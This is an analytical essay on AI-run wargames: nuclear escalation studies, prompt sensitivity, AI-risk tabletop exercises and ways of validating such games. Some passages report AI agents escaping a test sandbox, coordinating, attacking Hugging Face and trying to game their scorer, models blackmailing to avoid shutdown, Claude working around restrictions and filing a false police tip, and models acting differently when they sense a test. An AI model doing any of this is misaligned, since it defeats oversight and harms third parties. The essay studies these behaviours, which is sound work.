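| Limited nuclear strikes (3) | 450 to 725 | One strike on a military target, or several |
| Threats against cities (2) | 850 and 950 | Demand for surrender, final warning |
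| Strategic nuclear war (1) | 1000 | Attack on the capital and other cities |

Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. GPT-5.2's play depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it held back and lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median highest action also rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (in the range of threats against cities) with one. When little was at stake, Claude mostly did what it had announced, but at the nuclear level it usually went further. No model chose a concession in about 650 decisions.

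### What counts as nuclear use

Headlines reported tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 95 percent of the games. Payne counts any action with a value of 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, including two that only threaten cities. One of these threats was Claude's highest action in most of its games. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that players threatened cities three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, and all three threats came in games without a single strike, the share of games with a real strike falls from 20 out of 21 to 17 out of 21, or 81 percent, which is still very high.

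Some of the strikes may also have been accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The step above "Nuclear Threat" is "Limited Nuclear Use", so this rule could turn a threat into a strike. It also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen several limited strikes in one case and a final warning in the other. Gemini started the third war on purpose. Payne's table of how often each model crossed each threshold includes the two accidental wars, so it presumably includes accidental limited strikes as well.

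Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than counting by decision. A game counts if either player reaches 450 even once, and the games averaged about 16 turns. If each player had a 10 percent chance of reaching 450 on each turn, about 96 percent of games would count (1 − 0.9³¹). The models actually chose such an action 28 times in roughly 600 decisions, excluding the last turn of each game.

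In *Shall we play a game?*, an online summary of the study, Payne (2026) writes that opponents backed down 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, but in the study itself that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For actions of 450 or more, the study gives 18 percent in one place and 4 out of 28, or 14 percent, in another. By any of these figures, nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the opponent back down.

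### How much did the rules push the players?

In Payne's games, territory goes to the side that chose the action with the higher value, and a big enough lead wins the game. The briefings also discourage restraint. Players read in one scenario that backing down will make their allies desert them, and in another that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever made a concession, and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them. But the rules and briefings gave the models little reason to concede, regardless of their training.

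The rules can't explain everything, because different models responded very differently to the same crisis. In the scenario about deserting allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal. Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in a 16-turn game.

It is less certain that the deadlines caused GPT-5.2's change of behaviour. The games with deadlines also had different stories, several of them about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the two. The best evidence that the deadlines mattered comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which nobody's survival is at stake. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. In the last turn of one game, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover".

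### Ways out, until Red had a goal

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected a similar result when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In their first games, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without nuclear demonstrations. Finally, when they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

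Each version had only "a few runs", but that is enough to show that the early versions differed from Payne's games. If 95 percent of such games led to a nuclear strike, the chance of three in a row without one would be about 1 in 8,000. But three peaceful games would leave the true rate in this set-up very uncertain, and it could still be as high as 63 percent (since 0.37³ is about 0.05). The gap is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because the demonstrations in the first version would count as nuclear signalling in Payne's games.

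The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Payne's players had goals written into the game and chose their moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's early players had no set goals and described their moves in their own words. League and Dawson say they don't know which change mattered. Their own games suggest it was the goal, because the nuclear strikes came after the goal changed, but this rests on only a few runs.

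A goal is a different kind of detail from a menu of options, because real governments have goals. Red should be more dangerous when it has orders to settle a border dispute on its own terms. But if one sentence from the designer determines whether the simulation produces a nuclear war, the staff need good evidence that the real Red has the goal described in that sentence.

### Training text, goals or menus

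Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text for the escalation and urge strategists to write more about how to tolerate defeat. Rivera and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that research on how nations escalate might bias the models. But The Decoder quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on that study, as saying that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that "we don't really know why that is".

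Training text can't fully explain how the models behaved. League and Dawson's models avoided war in two versions of the game, and GPT-5.2 played peacefully for 40 turns against itself, although these models had presumably been trained on much the same text as the others. Models may learn an aggressive style of play from that text but use it only in some situations. The models' goals explain League and Dawson's results better than training text does, but they don't explain why models with the same goals behaved so differently in Payne's games.

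Menus could matter because they list a nuclear strike as an option on every turn, while a player who writes freely has to think of it. Six of Payne's 30 options count as nuclear use, so if two players picked at random for ten turns, 99 percent of their games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.8²⁰). The models were clearly not picking at random, since random players would have chosen a concession about a quarter of the time. A menu also doesn't seem to be necessary for nuclear war, because League and Dawson's players apparently reached it without one.

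League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effect of goals from that of menus by varying both over a few hundred runs, with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, the margin of error on each rate would be about 10 percentage points. The experiment would not test the idea about training text, because a single model has only one set of training data. League and Dawson also ask whether a model would escalate more if the prompt were in Mandarin or Russian. They cite research on countries where the government controls the press, in which models gave answers friendlier to the government when asked in the country's language.

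### Settings that nobody in the crisis has

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment and test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Less randomness in the answers ("temperature" of 0.01 instead of 1) | 48% |
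| Model first writes down thoughts on de-escalation | 57% |
| Model first writes down how to balance its aims and the risks | 28% |
| Prompt includes a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can manage their tendency to escalate. That may be fair for a model that advises officials, but the experiment did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims.

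The same numbers are a problem for a wargame. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and it corresponds to nothing in a crisis between states. A staff that wants to know how far two countries would escalate can't rely on a score that falls by almost half when someone changes a technical setting. Asking the model to think about de-escalation doesn't solve this, because the instruction itself makes the outcome calmer.

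Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, studied answers that models wrote in their own words. Five models advised the president in a slightly changed version of the Taiwan game that Lamparth and colleagues had given to experts. A program scored how much pairs of answers differed, from about 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gives a score of about 0.08, and changing a text's meaning gives about 0.37. Shrivastava and colleagues treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a difference in substance.

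When a model answered the same prompt 20 times, its answers typically differed in substance. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first told the president to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it give much the same answer each time. But when Shrivastava and colleagues reworded the prompt at temperature zero without changing its meaning, the answers differed again. For most models, rewording changed the answers about as much as raising the temperature to 0.2, which adds a little randomness. A staff that used only one wording at temperature zero could therefore easily mistake agreement between runs for robustness.

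The models did better on another test, in which replacing the names of the countries with colours made no significant difference to how consistent most of them were. The scores also compare texts rather than decisions, so two plans can be scored as very different even if the fleet holds its fire in both. As with an umpire, there is a noise floor, so a new wording matters only if it changes the answers more than rerunning the same wording does.

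### One sentence about a test

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Each prompt described five factors as either low or high, which gives 32 combinations. The models answered with a number from 0 (definitely no war) to 100 (definitely war). Every model judged each combination ten times, and ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

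The sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and the drop ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ended at almost exactly zero.

The sentence also changed which factors mattered most. The table shows how strongly each factor moved the answers, up or down, in standard deviations, so that the comparison is fair even though all the scores were lower with the sentence.

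| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| High civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| High domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| High military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| High economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but when it was added, civilian victims became the most important for 12. The ranking changed because the other four factors counted for less. The change in the importance of civilian victims was small enough to be chance.

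The average score can't show this. By Chupilkin's estimates, the models without the sentence were more willing to start a war that would probably succeed but kill many civilians than one that would probably fail but kill few, by about a third of a standard deviation (1.14 − 0.81). With the sentence, they were about equally willing to start either (0.79 − 0.88).

Suppose a model scores these two wars at 40 and 30 without the sentence, and at 12 and 14 with it. The average falls from 35 to 13. An analyst could restore the average by adding 22 points to each score, but the results, 34 and 36, would still rank the two wars in reverse order. That would be a serious error in a wargame, where the staff usually want to know which conditions would lead Red to attack.

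Chupilkin calls this evaluation reactivity, which means that a model answers differently when it is told, or led to believe, that it is being tested. The result doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. They may also have been reacting partly to the sentence's mention of human values, which a model could take as a hint about what to consider. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of the individual words. A version that asked the model to consider human values, without mentioning a test, would help separate these two effects.

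Designers of wargames have reason to worry about this, because a game can look a lot like a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences, and did not tell them they were in a simulation. Payne's countries are called State Alpha and State Beta, which a model is unlikely to take for real places. A model that recognizes a game might play more peacefully, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment did, or more aggressively because nothing real is at stake. None of these experiments shows which is more likely.

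### Would human players do better?

Human games might fail some of the same tests. League and Dawson point out that players' moods vary from day to day, and that games give people a strong bias towards action that real life does not. Rivera and colleagues cite research that found more nuclear use in wargames that relied heavily on computers, so the format of a game may matter for people too. People also behave differently when watched. A colonel who hears that a game will assess respect for civilian life will probably order fewer strikes near cities.

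We know much less about how wording affects human players, mainly because testing this is expensive. If half of the 48 expert teams in Lamparth and colleagues' game had read a reworded briefing, a difference in how often they chose an action might have had to be as large as 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. Human games may therefore seem robust only because hardly anyone has been able to check. Researchers can run human games as experiments, as CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* did with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, but few sponsors pay for enough games.

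Even so, sensitivity to wording is probably a worse problem in models than in human players. Forty-eight teams will read the same briefing somewhat differently, so an unfortunate phrase will sway only some of them. Players can also ask the organizers what an odd sentence means. Copies of one model are likely to react the same way, and using several models may not help much, since Chupilkin's sentence pushed all 20 in the same direction. However, a staff can try fifty wordings on a model in an afternoon to find out how much they matter, which would be impractical with 48 teams of experts.

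## Games about AI risk, where there is little past experience to check against

People can check a game about an amphibious landing against real landings, but games about AI risk mostly concern events that have never happened, such as AI systems escaping human control or two states racing to build an AI more capable than any person. A few organizers have still run such games often enough to report what they learned.

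### Three games and their players

Intelligence Rising, one of the oldest games about AI risk, began in 2018 as a loose role-play and gained firmer rules in 2019. Players represent states, mainly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which drew on the first 30 games, the designers wanted to explore plausible futures, identify critical decision points and educate the players. The three lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play. Drawing on what they saw while running the games, they stressed that AI races are destabilizing and that good outcomes depend on international cooperation. But the game puts its players in a race from the start, so it can show how people behave in a race but not whether one will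 happen.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, bases its tabletop exercise on its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable on the forecast's schedule. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted. Adler admits that a person in this role can't think of everything a superintelligence would.

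The result seems to depend heavily on the premises. One participant played two versions of the exercise. In the first, a competent and worried American government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. Another participant wished the results had depended less on the gamemaster's quick, improvised rulings, a long-standing problem with free adjudication.

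*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a game whose outcome depended almost entirely on one premise. After noticing that an AI had gone rogue, the players, who included AI researchers and former officials, had every server in the world unplugged. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players lost because most of them agreed afterwards that a superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by some method "we'd never even think of". They may be right, but they could have agreed on that without playing. The estimate that a worldwide shutdown would take months was more informative.

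The fullest published record is RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players act as senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

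Governments seem to have published little about any such games of their own, though current officials did play in RAND's.

### What RAND's players added to the scenario

RAND's main finding is that the players' response depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China from acting against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Because they could hardly do both, they asked for faster ways to identify an attacker and looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

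Some of this finding came from the scenario. RAND wrote an attack with no known culprit and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty, so it isn't surprising that they wanted better attribution. British planners in 1905 similarly took ideas from Grierson's scenario as lessons of his game. RAND's players did add that the best response to China and the best response to a rogue AI are incompatible. A reader can check this without trusting the game, as with Van Auken's argument about dry docks.

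By Brynen's test, the exercise was not really a wargame. RAND had written the second turn in advance, so the AI agents spread no matter what the players recommended in the first. The exercise therefore can't show whether any response would have worked. Smith and colleagues mostly avoid claiming that it can, and list what the players wanted to know, have and plan. In every run, for example, the players wanted to counterattack the AI but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have some of the tools they lacked.

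The list also depends on who played. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were the only players in the fourth run. The first three runs had 6 officials and 33 analysts, so their results mostly show how analysts think a government should respond. RAND deserves credit for publishing these numbers and running the scenario four times.

Even four groups can miss things. The public's reaction came up in only two of the runs, but Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that it was a serious concern for the AI industry by October 2026.

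### Nuclear war as the older example

Nuclear strategists have faced the same problem since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. They have no real nuclear war to check their games against. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 2 percent a year, there would be a 21 percent chance of getting through 77 years without one (0.98⁷⁷), so we can't tell from the record whether a game that implies such a risk is badly wrong.

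Strategists could still check parts of their games. Test explosions showed what the weapons do, and engineers could measure how long a missile takes to arrive. False alarms gave some evidence about people and procedures. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers compared it with the sensor readings and found no attack. The incident tested how they handled a warning, but not what a president would do after losing a city.

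Analysts can break down a game about AI risk in the same way. Suppose it ends in disaster only if four things happen: AI agents get out of a test environment, their developer fails to notice in time, the agents spread too widely to stop, and governments fail to cooperate. If each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. If the first two then happen, it rises to 25 percent. Those two events provide little evidence about the last two, so the 25 percent estimate is still mostly opinion.

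Technical premises are often the easiest to check. Whether a very capable AI could keep running on "a few computers here and there" after a worldwide shutdown depends on how much hardware it needs, which engineers can measure for existing models. Premises about timing can also be checked. *AI 2027* gives a date for superhuman AI, so within about a year people will know whether the schedule in the AI Futures Project's exercise was too fast.

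Readers may also need to check that a reported game took place. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its own operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread widely, and the next day the Air Force denied that anyone had run such a simulation.

### The July breach as a check on the scenarios

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with weaker safeguards than its public products. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside investigators examine what had happened between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings after six days at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI, independent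 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators concluded that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how the test scored them, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for answers, but agrees that most already had them. It adds that the effort was pointless, because the real scorer didn't make the check the agents expected.

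The breach allows a rough comparison with what the games assumed.

| Premise | Game | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One player is the AI, with one set of values | AI Futures Project | About 1,200 agents shared work and sometimes got in each other's way |
| The AI puts its own survival first | AI Futures Project, by a roll of the dice | Agents mostly wanted to pass a test, and some risked failing their own task to help others |
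| Nobody knows what the AI wants | RAND | Investigators could read much of the agents' written reasoning |
| It takes about a week to identify the attacker | RAND | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about nine days after the break-in began |
| People die and AI agents seize factories | RAND | The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data |

RAND's emphasis on attribution holds up best. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, by Forlini's account, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected the breach to its own test only when it contacted Hugging Face again about exposed credentials. RAND's players had asked whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack in the game, and had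 said the government would need help from AI companies to find out. In July, OpenAI had the records and identified the source. If it had kept poor records or wanted to hide its part, the search would probably have taken much longer.

The breach also exposed an institutional failure that a game can easily miss. An internal team at OpenAI had seen in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. A game can't reproduce this kind of failure if one person plays the whole company, because that player knows everything the company knows. A designer could fix this by splitting the company between two players who have to decide what to tell each other.

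*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five mistaken beliefs that Cotra, a specialist, held before the investigation, even though OpenAI had already published a first account. Cotra had been wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goals, how willing they were to make sacrifices for each other, and whether they would try to falsify records of their own actions. Scenario writers rely on experts like Cotra, so a game written in June would probably have been wrong about much the same things.

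This was one incident involving 2026 models, so it can't refute a game about a superintelligence in 2027, which assumes that AI has changed by then. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Cotra also expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. Smaller, dated forecasts like this can make a larger scenario testable, but this one may be hard to score because it concerns what agents could do, and nobody would see a presence that stayed hidden.

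Designers can also draw on more ordinary incidents. METR, the research organization that employs Wijk and Cotra, has documented 44 in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but one action, a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, was discovered only after about two months.

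A designer estimating how quickly a company would notice a misbehaving agent can therefore start from real delays of a week and two months. These are probably underestimates, since the list leaves out incidents nobody has noticed yet.

### Stand-ins and samples

When a language model plays a president in a wargame, its choices are evidence about presidents only to the extent that it decides as they do. The same limit applies when a person plays an AI system, as Adler did in the AI Futures Project's exercise. A model in that role is an example of the kind of system the game is about, so this may be one of the few roles in wargaming where replacing the human player with a model makes the evidence more direct.

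*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used models as stand-ins for companies in a simplified AI race that people had played in an earlier experiment. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. However, a winner may lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the race's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

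Companies in the game have a strong incentive to cut corners. If two companies play safe for all nine rounds, each earns 1 point a round and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one makes a single unsafe choice, it finishes half a step ahead with 110.4 points, while its rival has 8.6. Even with the maximum risk at 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine gives only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the company's expected score is about 99 points.

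In the human experiment, people's later choices tended to vary with what their opponent had just done, whether they were ahead, and how they had started. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could still respond very differently to their opponents and their position.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still be poor at tracking the race or working out expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on the answers, could change what they did later. So when a simulated company cuts corners to catch up, the model playing it may have mistaken who is ahead, and a staff would then learn little about how executives behave in a race.

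In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulations where they acted as AI systems with some freedom to act. In one simulation, an executive planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

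A year later, the July agents broke rules and harmed an outside company because they thought passing a test required it. So the simulations correctly showed that models from a leading developer might do such things to reach a goal. The threat of shutdown, which drove the blackmail scenario, doesn't seem to have mattered much in July.

A model's behavior in a game is a fair sample of how it behaves only if the instructions don't change its aims. If a designer gave a model Adler's dice roll and told it to value its own survival above humanity, the game would show how well the model plays a villain. The model would again be a stand-in, this time for an AI with different values. Epstein's exercise about the July breach used scripted moves, so its finding about the AI agents isn't evidence of how AI agents behave.

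The UK AI Security Institute came closer to a fair sample by giving models a job they might really do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during evaluations.

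Models that know they are being tested sometimes behave better and sometimes worse. One sentence about a test made the models in Chupilkin's experiment less willing to start a war. But the agents in July knew they were in a test, and thinking about how they would be scored led many of them to behave worse. Not all of them mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. In written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching a solution. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model's behaviour in a game is the best it is capable of.

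Running a game many times is more useful when the models are examples of the AI systems being studied than when they stand in for people. A thousand copies of one model are too similar to replace a thousand officers, but an AI company does run thousands of copies of a model, so the game should reproduce that similarity.

The number of agents also matters when a rare behaviour can spread. Suppose one agent in a thousand would leave a message for the others without permission. A game with 20 agents would include at least one such agent 2 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a game with 1,200 (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). In July the other agents then joined in, which no test of a single agent could have shown.

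A game also has to recreate the circumstances in which the behavior appears. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents mainly responsible also had unusually long to think. The same models would probably have looked harmless in a short game with easy tasks.

A game with many capable agents, nearly impossible tasks and plenty of time would be a much better sample, but it would closely resemble the test that led to the breach. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes the evaluations safer, but it may also help a model tell that it is in a test.

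## What should be shown before an AI-run game informs a decision

Every game has faults, so a staff needs a way to decide whether a particular game is good enough for a particular job. Armed forces already have such a procedure for computer models.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Defense Department divides the procedure for approving a model into three steps. Verification checks that the model matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

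A model of missile attacks on ships might specify that one missile in four hits. To verify the model, the developers run it many times and confirm that about a quarter of the missiles hit. To validate it, they compare it with firing trials, which might show that only one in eight hits. The model may still show which of two escort formations is better, because the error affects both. But if the navy wants to know how many missiles it must buy to score 40 hits, the model gives 160 when the right answer is 320. An official could reasonably accredit the model for the first use and refuse it for the second, so approval has to specify the use.

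Language models make verification harder, because many of a game's rules exist only as sentences in a prompt. They also make it easy to mistake verification for validation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models turned descriptions of games and open-ended situations into runnable formal models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The language models tended to add structure to the games, such as an extra level of bidding, and to omit expected structure from the open-ended situations, such as an interested party. Even a perfect planning program can't make up for such errors, because it plans for the wrong situation.

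Approval also has to name the version of the language model. *Snow Globe* (2025), a CIA-published article about the system that Hogan and Brennen built, describes the system as "model agnostic", meaning users can swap in a different language model. But a staff that tested the game with one model has learned little about how it works with another. A model's behavior can also change when someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military decision scenarios, found "catastrophic failures" in models compressed to 4 bits per stored number. League and Dawson want to keep models on local machines so that a vendor's update can't change the AI player halfway through a study. However, the newest commercial models, which decision makers may well be using, can't be run locally.

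### What auditors and handbooks ask for

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's analytical wargaming in 2023. It wanted the department to make planned and past games easier to find, examine the risks of relying on outside providers, and set common standards for educating wargamers. These changes would help a reviewer find an earlier game that contradicts the latest one, but they wouldn't establish whether either game was accurate.

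In its wargaming guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for a thinking adversary, an element of chance, and rulings whose reasons are open to scrutiny. A designer who leaves out a recommended feature should have a good reason and record it. The ministry also says that a sponsor who needs a number is probably using the wrong tool, since wargames are best at raising questions. That advice conflicts with the main selling point of AI-run games, which is that thousands of runs produce a percentage.

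A second British handbook, on influence wargaming, concentrates on umpires. According to Epstein, it recommends that umpires state their confidence in each outcome, give their reasons, and rotate. It also recommends that someone challenge their rulings and that organizers compare several methods of umpiring. A staff using language models could do all of this easily, though rotating between copies of one model would achieve very little.

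Downes-Martin and colleagues would add an independent peer review board, with real authority, to examine a game's objectives, assumptions, data, design, play, rulings and analysis. This is probably the most important of these proposals for AI-run games, because the office that builds such a game can also run it, umpire it and write the report without involving anyone else.

### A safety case or a program of experiments

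Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl argued in a 2026 position paper that no game run by language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written, checkable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. For a game, the case would specify what decision the game may inform, list the ways the game could mislead, and give the evidence that each is under control, so an outsider could challenge a particular step.

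Their paper names five failures that the case should deal with:

- Decision laundering: a choice that somebody has already made goes through a game and comes out looking like a finding.
- Opaque adjudication: nobody can reconstruct why the umpire ruled as it did.
- Role collapse: a model stops behaving like the character it was given, so that rivals begin to reason alike.
- Escalation through adjudication: the umpire's rulings make a conflict worse when the players' choices did not.
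- Failure of strategic imagination: play never leaves the range of moves and outcomes that the designers or the model already found familiar.

Human games have suffered from most of these failures. Millennium Challenge became a case of decision laundering when officials cited its scripted victory as proof of the concepts, and the oil exercises that left out the closure of Hormuz showed a failure of imagination. Role collapse is more specific to models, since a human playing Red at least wants to beat the person playing Blue.

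One reasonable worry about safety cases is that the term has become loose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for advanced AI diverge from the methods of established safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace traditional methods and terms with vague ones that let armed forces adopt AI at a lower standard. Another worry is that a safety case adds one more layer of decision laundering if the office that wants to use the game writes it and nobody with authority tries to refute it.

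League and Dawson instead emphasize calibration. They want a large program of experiments to measure how far AI players' behaviour departs from something outside the model. Besides the study of goals and menus, they propose one experiment to find out when models switch from reasoning to reciting history, and another to test whether findings about one model hold for others. They would also compare models with human players, and with calculated best strategies in games simple enough to solve. They admit that there is no single remedy for the lack of data on nuclear war.

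The two proposals complement each other. A safety case written today would have large gaps in its evidence, and League and Dawson's experiments would fill some of them. Their program doesn't say what a ministry should do before the results are in. Matlin and Riedl's proposal covers that period, since a safety case with a large gap should fail. A staff can also produce a good deal of the evidence itself.

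### Past crises the model may have read about

The obvious test is to replay a crisis whose outcome is known. *WARBENCH* calls for more such tests, using accurate historical data instead of invented questions. But the outcome may already be in the model's training data, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a staff replays ten crises and the model remembers how seven of them ended. If it gets 40 percent of the other three right, it will score about 82 percent overall. Its accuracy in a new crisis would be 40 percent, but the staff will rely on it as if it were 82 percent.

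Changing the names of the countries helps a little, but a model can still recognize the Cuban missile crisis from an island, a blockade and a thirteen-day standoff. Scenarios that follow the history more closely are easier to recognize.

League and Dawson's proposed study of recitation suggests a better check. The staff first gives the model the crisis as it happened, then gradually changes the facts until the historical choice makes no sense. For example, Napoleon could lose half his army in 1810. If the model still has France invade Russia in 1812, it is reciting. If it changes course at about the point where a sensible commander would, that is some evidence of reasoning. League and Dawson expect models to recite less when given more detailed information about the state of the game. This check can detect recitation, but it can't show that the choices in the altered versions are right, since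 nobody knows what Napoleon would have done.

Crises that began after the model's training ended make a cleaner test. A model trained before February 2026 could play Iran in the war that followed, and the staff could see whether it relied on mines, as Pentagon planners expected, or on drones. The model would need to run without internet access so that it could not look up the outcome. The briefing can also leak the outcome, because someone writing the scenario afterwards knows that drones mattered and is likely to mention them. The safest briefing contains only documents from before the war.

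There are few such crises, and each one stops being a fair test for the next model once it is in that model's training data. A model that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The actual outcome of a crisis may also have been unlikely, so a good model will sometimes be wrong.

### Games with human experts

In matched games, people and models face the same crisis with the same information. The crisis can be invented, which avoids leakage. These games show whether models decide like the people who played, but the staff needs a second group of experts for comparison to interpret the result.

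A model that matches the experts can still be wrong. If a model picks the same option as the experts in 90 percent of disputes, its accuracy can differ from theirs by at most 10 percentage points. Green's role-players were right about 62 percent of the time, so a model that matched them that closely would be right between 52 and 72 percent of the time. League and Dawson therefore describe the comparison as a way to learn whether models play like humans, and say it would not validate the models' moves.

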